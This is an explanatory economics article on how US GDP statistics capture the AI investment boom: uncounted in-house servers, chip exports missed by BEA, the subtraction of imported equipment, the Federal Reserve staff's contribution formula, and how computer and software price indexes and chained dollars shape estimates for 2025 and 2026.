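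### Three estimates for the AI boom

The accounts miss at least a substantial part of the AI boom, according to Klein (2025) in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* and economists at Goldman Sachs. Lichtenberg (2025) reports the Goldman figures in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Official figures | After correction |
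|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | Extra GDP in Q2 2025 because of the AI boom | 0.2–0.3% | 0.6% |
| Morningstar | AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs | AI's addition to GDP since 2022 | $45 billion (0.2%) | $160 billion (0.7%) |

Klein compares the capex of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with the three BEA lines that match it best: data-centre buildings, computers and communication equipment. Klein estimates that GDP would be about 0.4% higher than reported if the official data fully included the five companies' capex.

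The weakness of this estimate is that capex is worldwide and, as the Federal Reserve (2026) points out, includes land. The five companies were spending a little under $320 billion a year in early 2025. If 30% of that went abroad, as Epoch AI's rough US share for hyperscalers implies, foreign sites took about $95 billion, roughly four-fifths the size of Klein's $120 billion gap. The estimate therefore depends on how much is subtracted for foreign sites and land. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, is more cautious, saying that the official data "may also be undercounting" some of the spending but that companies' figures are hard to match with BEA's.

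Goldman's $160 billion is an estimate of everything AI infrastructure added, including $45 billion already in official figures. The remaining $115 billion is the amount missing from GDP, the figure in Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*.

Goldman's figure of 0.7% of GDP for $160 billion implies GDP of about $23 trillion, which is close to its value in chained 2017 dollars. With GDP at about $30 trillion in current dollars, $160 billion is a little over 0.5%, and the unrecorded $115 billion is just under 0.4%. The latter happens to be almost the same as Klein's gap.

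Goldman's economists calculated the $160 billion from the revenue of companies that sell AI infrastructure, after removing the effect of price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad and imported inputs. They blame the shortfall on BEA's treatment of semiconductors as intermediate inputs, but that treatment causes no error when a company sells the finished machine. Their method probably also counts profits that American chip designers earn on foreign-made chips, and those profits are missing from GDP for a different reason. The $115 billion is therefore a poor guide to how many servers the accounts miss.

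Morningstar's correction is the hardest to assess because its analysts don't show how they calculated it. They attribute the extra 0.2 points to BEA's "undermeasurement of IT equipment investment", partly in reply to Goldman's separate claim that imports cancelled out AI investment in 2025. An extra 0.2 points would mean that unrecorded investment rose by about $60 billion in one year, roughly twice the rise that Byrne and colleagues found over the whole of 2007 to 2015.

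That is possible, given how fast spending on AI hardware has grown. If it happened, it would raise AI's share of the growth in business investment. Adding $60 billion to both the AI lines and the total changes the 2025 shares like this:

| Lines counted as AI | Share as published | Share with $60 billion added |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 44% | 53% |
| All information processing equipment | 53% | 60% |
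| Information processing equipment and software | 75% | 79% |

The narrowest definition changes most, because the extra servers are large compared with what it already counts.

Some evidence points against a gap as large as Klein's. The estimate by Brandsaas and colleagues uses developers' total costs for building projects, so it should include servers regardless of who assembled them. It was about $180 billion at an annual rate for the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with about $200 billion in BEA's data after removing ordinary computer purchases. If BEA had missed $120 billion of equipment, the estimate from building projects should have been much higher than BEA's.

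This check can't rule out a smaller gap, because the simulations have a wide range and the project values may not always include every server. By the second quarter of 2026, the project estimate was about $80 billion above BEA's data. Construction delays probably explain much of that difference, but servers missing from BEA's data could explain some. A gap of a few tenths of a percent of GDP remains plausible, and the lower end looks more likely.

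### What BEA counts

According to BEA's handbook, investment in principle includes equipment that a company makes for itself (own-account production). BEA also estimates some related costs directly, such as the cost of installing communication equipment.

For most equipment, BEA sets the split between investment and intermediate inputs in benchmark years, when it has detailed data from the Economic Census, and largely carries those ratios forward. If cloud companies start building more of their own servers between benchmarks, the quarterly calculation doesn't pick up the change. BEA counts all semiconductors as intermediate inputs, so it uses no ratio for them.

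Economists outside BEA disagree about how much own-account equipment the accounts miss. Byrne and colleagues wrote that the accounts do "not fully" capture it. Brandsaas and colleagues state in a footnote that BEA's equipment figures exclude servers assembled in-house, but they cite the earlier work by Byrne and colleagues for this. The handbook chapter that describes the semiconductor rule dates from November 2019 and doesn't explain how BEA would find servers that a company never sells.

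BEA announced no change to this for its annual update of September 30, 2026. BEA (2026) said in August that this year's changes to its methods would improve its estimates of inflation-adjusted consumer spending. Its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes new price measures for investment advice, legal services and household software, none of which affects chips or servers.

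BEA's 2026 annual update brought in new data that could change the equipment figures. BEA had relied on the Census Bureau's Annual Survey of Manufactures for data on what American factories shipped. Census has folded that survey into a new one, and BEA planned to use the new survey's 2023 results where they were good enough. The revisions run from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. Better shipment data can correct the number of servers that factories sell, but not the number that companies build for themselves.

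### American chips made abroad

A related gap concerns who earns the money on AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them (it is "fabless"), so much of what a data centre pays for an imported Nvidia chip is income for an American company.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made in Taiwan and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which charges an American data centre $50,000 for the chip and its share of the server. BEA records $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. But $30,000 of the final price is for Nvidia's work in the US. If BEA recorded that as an export, GDP would be $30,000 higher.

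BEA doesn't record these sales as exports because it relies on customs documents, which only cover goods that cross the US border, and Nvidia sells these chips while they are still abroad. Epoch AI looked for the money elsewhere in the accounts and couldn't find it. Nvidia doesn't license its designs to the factories, so there is no payment for intellectual property. The accounts have a category for goods that an American company buys and resells abroad, but it only covers goods resold in the same condition, and Nvidia's chips are packaged and tested first.

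The problem doesn't affect every American company that manufactures overseas. When Apple imports an iPhone, BEA counts only what Apple paid the factory as an import, so the markup stays in GDP. Apple usually sells iPhones abroad through a foreign affiliate, which sends the markup back as a payment for intellectual property.

This gap is separate from the one for in-house servers, but both can apply to the same chip. For example, a cloud company might import a $100 chip as a part for its own server, after the chip's American designer paid $25 to have it made abroad.

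| | Investment | Exports | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Counting the server as investment | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Also counting the designer's earnings | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |

Recorded GDP is $175 too low, which is more than the chip cost. Only the first correction changes business investment. If a data centre buys a finished server, BEA already counts the server's full price as investment, including Nvidia's markup. The missing exports therefore affect AI's contribution to GDP but not its share of investment growth.

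Epoch AI estimates that missing exports lowered published GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to August 2026. It uses Nvidia's US operating profit as a stand-in for those exports. This makes the estimate too low in one respect, because the missing exports equal Nvidia's whole markup, and operating profit leaves out the part that pays researchers and other staff. But the markup on any chips that Nvidia imports at cost and sells in the US is already in GDP, as it is for iPhones, so including the profit on those chips would make the estimate too high.

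Epoch AI also calculates that the understatement could reach almost two percentage points of growth a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. Few companies as large as Nvidia can sustain such growth, so the calculation is more useful as a warning about the accounting than as a forecast.

International guidelines recommend counting such sales as exports of the designer's country. Taiwan follows them and leaves Nvidia's markup out of its GDP, so neither country counts it. BEA considered adopting this treatment about a decade ago but decided against it, partly because it lacked the data. Critics had also objected that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing back to the US. BEA's manual still excluded these sales in June 2026.

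Gross domestic income (GDI) may help check for both gaps. It adds up wages, profits and other income from production, and in theory it equals GDP. Nvidia's American profits count as income wherever its chips are made. A cloud company that buys chips for its own servers books them as assets, so the purchase doesn't reduce its profits as a running cost would. GDI should therefore include most of what GDP misses, and large gaps should push it above GDP.

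In the first quarter of 2026, however, GDI was 0.9% below GDP, on the figures available before the September update. The gaps could still be real, because GDI has errors too, such as income that Americans don't report to tax authorities. If the missing servers and exports were growing quickly, GDI should at least have grown faster than GDP, but a change in unreported income could hide that too.

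## Subtracting imported equipment to find the contribution to GDP growth

Most of the computers in an American data centre come from abroad, and GDP counts only what the country produces. AI spending can therefore account for most of the growth in business investment and still add little to GDP. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised GDP growth before subtracting imported computers and 0.14 points afterwards, according to Federal Reserve staff estimates reported by Axios.

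### Why BEA subtracts imports

In its advance estimate for that quarter, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) described imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". The subtraction only removes imports that BEA has already counted in other components of GDP, such as investment. If an American company buys $50 million of servers from Taiwan, the output of American factories doesn't change. Investment and imports both rise by $50 million, so GDP doesn't change either.

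*Goldman Sachs, Others, Say AI Contributed "Basically Zero" To 2025 US Economy* (JL, 2026) reposts a Washington Post article by Shira Ovide in which Hannah Rubinton, co-author of the St. Louis Fed's 39% estimate, uses a sofa to explain how GDP treats imports. If a store pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000, GDP mostly records the $500 difference. Ovide adds that a $50,000 American-made truck with $10,000 of foreign parts adds $40,000 to GDP.

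Importing the servers from Taiwan doesn't make the country poorer. The company has spent $50 million and owns servers worth that much, but GDP measures production over a period, not what people own. Stopping the servers at the border would lower investment and imports by the same amount, so GDP would be no higher. It would soon be lower, because the company would have no reason to put up a building for servers it couldn't buy. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, argues that imported servers, which enter the country almost free of tariffs, are fuelling the investment boom.

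Servers can also add to GDP after they arrive. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a large rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. When consumers, governments or foreign customers buy what the rack produces, that revenue counts towards GDP, wherever the rack was made. The US has to pay for an imported rack with exports or by borrowing from foreigners, and it loses if nobody uses the rack. Unused servers built in the US would also be a loss, but GDP would count their production as growth.

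### How much of a data centre is American

The quickest way to correct for imports is to multiply the gross contribution by the domestic share of spending. Brandsaas and colleagues offer a "ballpark" share based on 2024 data. They assume that domestic structures account for 30% of data-centre investment and equipment for 70%, and that four-fifths of the equipment comes from abroad:

domestic share = 30% + 70% × (1 − 80%) = 44%

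A $10 billion data centre would then have $3 billion of structures and $7 billion of equipment. About $5.6 billion of the equipment would be imported, so $4.4 billion, or 44% of the total, would count towards GDP. Applying that share to the simulations reduces data centres' contribution to growth in current-dollar GDP in 2025 from 0.41 to 0.18 percentage points. For 2026, the range falls from 0.75 to 1.11 points before subtracting imports to 0.33 to 0.49 points after.

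The domestic share may well be lower now. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes that 75% of the extra data-centre spending goes on imports. The assumed import share is close to 90% for computers, 80% for communication equipment and about 10% for construction. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP, and imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that. Furman adds that trade data suggest an even higher import share.

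The mix of spending has also changed since 2024. The trend method puts data-centre investment at an annual rate of about $290 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with buildings making up only about 23%. With that mix, the domestic share falls from 44% to 38% using the Federal Reserve economists' 80% import share for equipment, and to about 28% using Furman's import shares for computers and construction, so 44% is too high for 2026 on either set of import shares.

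A fixed share is useful for forecasts because nobody knows next year's imports. But it assumes that extra spending is split between foreign and American goods as past spending was on average, and the boom has changed that split. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that imports of AI-related products have grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports, according to Fortune (2026).

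### The Federal Reserve staff's formula

Subtracting actual imports each quarter avoids having to guess what share of equipment is imported. Soto and colleagues count software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment, then add the contribution of net exports (exports minus imports) of computers, peripherals and parts. Because imports far exceed exports, adding this contribution usually lowers the total.

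They calculate each category's contribution to annualised GDP growth like this:

C = 100 × (N₀ ÷ Y₀) × 4 × (R₁ ÷ R₀ − 1) + (N₁ ÷ Y₁) × (G − g)

N is spending on the category in current dollars, R is the same spending adjusted for price changes, and Y is GDP in current dollars. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the previous and current quarters. G is the annualised growth rate of real GDP, with compounding, and g is four times real GDP's growth over the quarter, both in percent.

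The first part of the formula is share times growth rate, with quarterly growth multiplied by four. The second part spreads the effect of compounding across the categories and is tiny at normal growth rates. In the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at a 2.1% rate, G − g was less than 0.02 percentage points, and the computer-import category's portion was about 0.0003 points.

Not all imported computers are investment. Some are laptops for consumers, and BEA's tables don't separate them. Soto and colleagues therefore multiply the share N₀ ÷ Y₀ for trade by a weight:

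w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

The calculation for imports uses total imports of each type, leaving out cars and food, and the one for exports uses total exports.

We can calculate the import side for the first quarter of 2026, using the previous quarter as a check. Imports of computers, peripherals and parts were $435.7 billion at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025 (FRED, *Imports of goods* series for that category). Adjusted for prices, they rose from $472.6 billion that quarter to $573.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (FRED, *Real Imports of goods*). Imports of all capital goods rose from $1,216 billion to $1,400 billion (FRED, *Imports of goods* series for capital goods). The table uses round figures of $800 billion for consumer goods imports and $31 trillion for GDP.

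| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer imports in the previous quarter, share of GDP | 1.16% | 1.41% |
| Real growth over the quarter | 20.2% | 21.3% |
| Growth multiplied by four | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Drag on GDP growth before weighting, points | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Weight for capital goods | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Drag after weighting, points | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Federal Reserve staff's drag, after adding exports | 0.61 | 0.45 |

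The result is close to the staff's figure in the fourth quarter. In the first quarter it is about 0.3 points larger, and most of that difference should come from exports of computers and parts, which the staff's figure includes and this calculation leaves out. Some of those exports were probably chips and circuit boards going to Mexico for assembly. Changing the guess about consumer goods to $700 billion or $900 billion changes the first-quarter drag by only about 0.04 points.

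These are the staff's results for the two quarters, in percentage points of annualised GDP growth.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross contribution of AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers, peripherals and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Removing the weight, and assuming that exports have about the same weight as imports, would reduce the net contribution from 0.73 points to about 0.5 in the first quarter and from 0.14 to about −0.3 in the fourth.

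The weight of 0.60 is probably too low. It treats 40% of imported computers, or about $170 billion at the end of 2025, as if consumers had bought them. A year earlier, the country imported only $226 billion of computers for all purposes, and consumers can't have accounted for much of the increase since then. Using this weight assumes that computers are split between companies and households like imported goods in general, but the boom is in servers, which households don't buy. The staff's net contributions are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least if all the software they count is for AI.

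### When imports and investment don't match

Subtracting imports from investment works only if the imported goods are the ones companies invested in during the same quarter. In 2025 the two series often diverged. The table shows quarterly changes in the FRED series for imports and for business investment in computers, in billions of dollars at annual rates.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Whole year |
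|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of computers, peripherals and parts | +78 | +32 | +22 | +77 | +210 |
| Investment in computers | +37 | +31 | +27 | +45 | +140 |
| Difference | +41 | +1 | −5 | +32 | +70 |

Imports grew by $70 billion more than investment, which taken literally would mean that 150% of the extra computers came from abroad. Some of the imports must have gone into warehouses, to consumers, to other countries as re-exports, or into servers that companies built for themselves and BEA did not count.

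Timing alone can distort the net contribution, for example when $10 billion of servers reach an American distributor's warehouse in March and a data centre buys them in April.

| Billions of dollars | Q1 | Q2 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction for imports | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Change in inventories | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Equipment investment | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| GDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment investment minus imports | −10 | +10 | 0 |

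BEA's GDP figure is right in both quarters because the change in inventories offsets the delay between importing equipment and counting it as investment. But an analyst who subtracts imports from equipment investment and ignores inventories would wrongly conclude that AI lowered GDP in the first quarter and raised it in the second.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. Real computer imports rose 21% in the first quarter and fell 6% in the second, while spending on computers kept rising. In the Federal Reserve formula, a 6% fall would add about 0.4 points to annualised growth before weighting, even if American factories produced no more. In August, Menzie Chinn compared investment in information processing equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), and concluded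 that the two roughly cancelled out except in the second quarter.

Averaging several quarters removes much of this problem. The Federal Reserve staff's 0.14 and 0.73 average about 0.44, which is a better guide to that half-year than either number alone. Even an annual figure can mislead if imports surge in December and companies install the equipment in January.

Tariffs caused the largest mismatch. Computer imports fell at a 31.9% annualised rate in the last quarter of 2024, according to FRED's *Real Imports of Goods*. They then rose at a 236.1% annualised rate in the first quarter of 2025, or about 35% over the three months, as companies hurried to buy before new tariffs took effect. Rubinton thinks the rush distorted growth and made AI look more important than it was in early 2025.

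In net estimates, the rush instead makes AI's contribution look too small while the goods are arriving. The gross contribution of information processing equipment and software fell from 1.30 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.80 in the second, but Carpinelli and colleagues find that the contribution net of imports doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6.

Tariffs are a weaker explanation for the surge at the end of 2025 because, according to Cato, President Trump had by then exempted servers and related goods from the global tariffs. Companies may still have worried about new tariffs on chips, but the main reason was probably that they were buying far more servers.

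Imported parts are harder to subtract than finished computers. If an American factory builds a $100 server with $60 of imported chips, investment includes the whole $100. The trade data count those chips as semiconductors, so subtracting only imports of computers, peripherals and parts leaves the foreign $60 in AI's contribution. Subtracting all semiconductor imports removes too much, because they include chips for cars, phones and washing machines, and the accounts don't show which products the chips went into.

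Imported chips that are sent to Mexico for assembly and return inside servers appear twice in the import data. Subtracting imports without adding back exports therefore subtracts their value twice. Soto and colleagues avoid this by using net trade.

Analysts also need to subtract imports of the same kinds of goods they count as investment. Waugh's wide list of AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Computer hardware was about half of that list, according to Axios, and the rest included networking gear, electrical equipment and cooling systems. An analyst who counts only computers and software as AI investment should therefore not subtract imported cooling systems, but one who counts all of a data centre's equipment should.

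### Estimates for 2025, from zero to 0.4 points

Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 and that much of it adds to the GDP of Taiwan and Korea instead, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026). Other economists who subtract imports find small positive contributions.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Net contribution, points |
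|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment | 2025 | "basically zero" |
| TD Securities | AI investment less AI-related imports | 2025 | about zero |
| Brandsaas and colleagues | Data-centre buildings and equipment | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 0.18 |
| Joseph Politano | AI-related spending | 2025 | 0.2 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Information processing equipment and software | Q1 to Q3 2025, average | 0.37 |
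| Morningstar | AI investment, including buildings and AI services | 2025 | 0.4 |

How to treat software is probably the most important choice. Carpinelli and colleagues report how much software added to growth in private fixed investment. Scaled to GDP, their figures give the following contributions, in percentage points of annualised growth.

| 2025 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment and software, gross | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
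| Software alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both, after subtracting imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Software accounts for nearly all of the net contribution. After subtracting imports, hardware contributed about −0.1, 0 and 0.1 points. The true figures may be a little lower, because the amount subtracted looks small in the second and third quarters. Computer imports alone would have taken about 0.4 and 0.2 points from growth in those quarters, before adding back exports.

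Leaving software out and subtracting imported hardware therefore gives a contribution close to zero for 2025. Counting all software gives something like the Bank of Italy's average of 0.37 percentage points, or about 15% of average growth over those three quarters, a little less than the 20% in the paper. Not all software investment is for AI, so the contribution measured this way should lie between the two.

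Morningstar's analysts make a similar criticism of the zero estimate. They say it omits data-centre structures, equipment other than computers, and spending on AI services that the accounts record as investment in intangibles. The criticism about structures is fair, because buildings are the part of a data centre most clearly produced in the US. The case for including intangibles depends on how much of that software and research is for AI.

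"Basically zero" may also be a small positive number rounded down. In September 2025, Goldman's economists estimated that AI had added about 0.1 percentage points a year to measured growth since 2022, and 0.3 points on their own "true" measure, according to Fortune (2025). A team led by Elsie Peng gave the same two figures for 2026, even though it expected AI to add 3.3 points to growth in capital spending, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

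These figures already count construction workers' pay, because the price of a building includes it. Investment strategist Lance Roberts, in the Advisor Perspectives article, says he thinks the figures are too low, partly because they leave this pay out. The workers' spending in shops is a further effect, and depends on whether they would otherwise have been working elsewhere.

TD Securities' estimate of zero depends heavily on the fourth quarter of 2025. FXStreet's *US GDP* reports TD's calculation that AI investment added 0.7 points to growth in that quarter and AI-related imports subtracted 1.3. Investment had outpaced imports in the previous three quarters, but the fourth-quarter surge in imports cancelled that gain. If companies installed some of the imported equipment in early 2026, the calculation understates AI's contribution to growth in 2025 and will overstate it in 2026.

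TD and the Federal Reserve staff give almost the same gross contribution for that quarter, 0.7 and 0.75 points, but TD's figures imply a net contribution of −0.6 points, while the staff's is 0.14. Most of the gap is probably because TD includes semiconductors among the imports and the staff's weight removes about 40% of the computer imports.

Politano, who writes the newsletter Apricitas Economics, calculates that AI-related spending contributed about 0.2 of the 2.2 percentage points of GDP growth in 2025, or about a tenth. Like Goldman, he subtracts imports, which economists rarely do when calculating a single sector's contribution. He told Ovide that AI is "a special case, because so much is imported".

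Gross estimates for the same year are much higher. GlobeSt (2026) reports that MRB Partners, an investment research firm, put the average gross contribution over the first three quarters at about 0.9 percentage points, just under 40% of growth. MRB's estimate was smaller after adjusting for imports. Rubinton stands by the St. Louis Fed's 39% but told Ovide that it is probably the maximum, partly because it includes spending on software, computers and research that wasn't all for AI.

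Carpinelli and colleagues also checked their result without import data. Each American industry's value added already excludes whatever it bought from abroad, so they added up the contributions of computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than the 0.3 and 0.6 from investment less imports.

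This supports a positive contribution, but it measures the value added of whole industries rather than investment. The industries include ordinary IT consulting and cloud services, and they leave out construction workers. Their value added also rises when consumers pay for chatbots, which is not investment. This evidence therefore probably cannot rule out Hatzius's view, which is about investment alone.

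### One year measured three ways

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, calculates AI's share of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 on three definitions, with the following results.

| What ING counts | Share of GDP growth, year to Q2 2026 | Average over the past four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction | 50.2% | 46.6% |
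| Computers and peripheral equipment, and software | 44% | 43.3% |
| Computers and software, less net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors | 36% | 37% |

Knightley prefers the second list to the first because information processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers. He calls the 36% "the fairest measure", although his chart for it also seems to include data-centre construction. He then rounds down to "around a third" because some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI.

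Subtracting net imports lowers ING's share by eight percentage points, which is surprisingly little. GDP grew by about 2.3% over the year, and 8% of that growth is about 0.2 percentage points. According to BEA, real computer imports rose 45%, from $372 billion to $540 billion. Because these imports were 1.1% of GDP, their rise alone would have subtracted about 0.5 percentage points from GDP growth. Rising exports of computers and chips offset perhaps 0.15 points of that.

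Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how Knightley adjusted imports for prices. He used a producer price index for electronic components, which had risen fast, so the adjustment removed a lot of the growth in imports. BEA's real imports, which are used to calculate GDP, grew faster. Using BEA's series for computers and the same allowance for exports would bring ING's share down to about 30%, and also subtracting semiconductors might lower it further.

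A third of growth is therefore a plausible upper estimate for that year. It still counts all software growth as AI, except for Knightley's small allowance for non-AI growth.

In Chinn's November comparison on Econbrowser, imports cancelled out investment in the third quarter of 2026, which implies a much lower contribution to GDP growth, close to zero. BEA's second estimate had revised both imports and investment upwards.

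Chinn's method subtracts as much as possible. It counts imports of all semiconductors, including those for cars and phones, without adding back exports of chips and computers. It also leaves out construction. Spending on data-centre buildings rose by roughly $23 billion at an annual rate between the second and third quarters. That is about 0.07% of GDP, or 0.3 points of annualised growth before adjusting for prices, and nearly all of it was domestic production.

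## Prices and revisions

Knightley's 36% would have been closer to 30% with a different price index for imports. Every real growth rate depends on a price index, and for computers and software the choice of index can matter as much as the choice of which categories of investment to count.

### Turning dollars into quantities

BEA's deflators equal 100 in 2017, so:

real spending = nominal spending ÷ (price index ÷ 100)

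The deflator for gravel is easy to find because gravel is the same product every year. Chips improve, so statisticians have to decide how much of a new chip's price reflects better quality. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips for $30 million and, a year later, 1,000 of the next model for $36 million. Each new chip does twice as much work.

| Treatment of the new chip | Price change | Growth in real investment |
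|---|---|---|
| The same product at a higher price | +20% | 0% |
| Twice as much product | −40% | +100% |

In the second row, the computing power of one old chip used to cost $30,000 and now costs $18,000. An index that did not adjust for the improvement would show no growth in investment, although the company had bought twice as much computing power.

Statisticians can adjust prices for quality by comparing only models that were on sale in both periods, or by estimating what buyers pay for speed, memory and other features (a hedonic index). Neither method settles what "twice as good" means. A chip that is twice as fast on one test may be worth much less than double to a company whose programs have to wait for data from another machine.

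### Sixty years of computer prices

BEA's price index for computer investment was 813,997 in 1959, according to FRED, so computing that cost $100 in 2017 would have cost about $814,000 in 1959. The index fell 73% in its first four years and by an average of 14% a year from 1959 to 2017.

The computer price index then almost stopped falling. Baker writes that computer prices fell for decades until the AI boom, but in FRED's annual figures the change came earlier. The index was 97.8 in 2021, only 2% lower than in 2017, and it rose 3.7% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month. By 2025 it was 103.7.

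Chips kept improving over those years, so either sellers captured more of the gains through higher prices or the index missed some of the improvement. These explanations are hard to tell apart. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates of spending and computing power imply that the price of a unit of AI computing fell about 23% in 2025, while BEA's index rose 1.6%. But their estimate uses rental prices and covers only AI chips, while BEA's index covers purchases of all computers, including laptops.

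The table shows how much a missed improvement would matter for 2025. It applies two lower price paths to the 74.8% rise in dollar spending on computers between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025.

| Change in computer prices during 2025 | Real growth in computer investment | Computers' share of real growth in business investment |
|---|---|---|
| +1.8% (official) | 72% | 59% |
| −10% | 94% | 65% |
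| −20% | 118% | 70% |

The share moves less than the growth rate because extra real investment in computers also raises the total.

The effect on GDP growth would be much smaller. Most computers are imported, so understating their quality makes both real investment and real imports look too small, and the two errors largely cancel. They don't cancel completely because BEA uses separate price indexes for investment and imports. At the end of 2025, the import price of computers and parts (nominal imports divided by real imports) was about 8% below its 2017 level, while the price index for computer investment was 4% above its 2017 level, according to FRED.

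### Nominal and real growth in the third quarter of 2026

Prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to advance BEA data cited by Baker, who blames demand for chips.

For real growth, the nearest figure is the 37.4% in the same release. It probably covers all information processing equipment, but Inside the Suits put real growth in computers alone at 38% a year over the first three quarters, so it is a reasonable stand-in. Nominal growth was then about 55%:

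1.374 × 1.131 ≈ 1.55

The table compares that with earlier quarters, using price changes from BEA and real growth from FRED. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from FRED's price index and year-on-year growth rates. All figures are annualised percentages.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 14 | 13.1 |
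| Real investment | 103.7 | 61.7 | 46.6 | 80.0 | about 75 | about 37 |
| Nominal investment | 106 | 68 | 50 | 80 | about 100 | about 55 |

Nominal and real growth in spending on computers were nearly the same in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, higher prices accounted for more than a quarter of nominal growth. The annual rate of spending rose by about $47 billion that quarter, from $406 billion in the second quarter, and roughly $13 billion of the increase came from higher prices.

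"Spending on computers grew at a 55% rate" and "investment in computers grew at a 37% rate" can both be true, because the first figure is nominal and the second is real, meaning adjusted for price changes. The nominal figure helps show how companies will pay for the boom, and the real figure helps show how much equipment they are installing. Headline GDP growth is also real, so only the real figure is comparable with it. Computers are about 1.25% of GDP, so they contributed nearly 0.5 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the third quarter, before subtracting imports. Using the nominal rate by mistake would give 0.7 points.

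Even the real figure may be too low. If some of the 13.1% price increase reflected better chips, companies bought more computing power than BEA recorded.

### Software prices

The price index for business software has changed direction repeatedly. The table combines BEA's price changes with dollar spending on software in the accounts, again as annualised percentages.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
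|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal investment | 9 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Price | −8.1 | −12.0 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Real investment | 19 | 27 | 4 | 4 |

Companies increased their dollar spending at the same pace in the second and third quarters, but real growth fell from 27% to 4% because the price index swung by 19 points. This explains most of an apparent slowdown in the AI boom. The gross contribution of information processing equipment and software to GDP growth fell from 0.8 percentage points to 0.2 between those quarters, and software accounted for about 0.5 points of that fall, according to the Bank of Italy's figures.

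Software prices probably didn't behave this way. They fell at an 11.7% rate again in the first quarter of 2026, which might mean that the seasonal adjustment is imperfect, though five quarters are too few to tell. Over 2025 as a whole, the swings mostly cancelled out and prices fell about 2.6%, so a four-quarter change measures real software investment more reliably than any single quarter.

BEA's annual update of September 30, 2026 changed a different software price index, the one for household spending on software and accessories. BEA used to deflate that spending with the consumer price index for the same category. According to BEA, the new index combines the consumer price index with producer price indexes for game publishing and for hosting and other IT infrastructure services, to better match what households buy.

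The change does not affect real business investment. It can still slightly alter AI's share of GDP growth, because it changes real consumer spending and therefore total GDP growth. The same is true of the update's other price changes, which cover legal services and investment advice. For investment advice, BEA now estimates the quantity from employment in the industry instead of dividing spending by a producer price index.

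### Why the real parts don't add up

Price changes also explain why real components don't add up to real totals. Suppose an economy makes computers and one other good, and the price of computers falls by 90%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 10 at $10 = $100 | 100 at $1 = $100 |
| Everything else | 900 at $1 = $900 | 1,000 at $1 = $1,000 |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Output doubled from $1,000 to $2,000 at year 1 prices, but rose only 21%, from $910 to $1,100, at year 2 prices. Neither set of prices is the right one, so BEA takes the geometric average of the two growth factors, which gives 55% growth in this example. It does this for each pair of neighbouring periods and links the results, which is why it calls the linked figures "chained" dollars.

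The real total in year 2 is therefore $1,555 in year 1 dollars. But real computer output is $1,000 and everything else is another $1,000, so the parts add up to $2,000. Dividing real computer output by the real total would make computers 64% of the economy, although people spend only 9% of their money on them.

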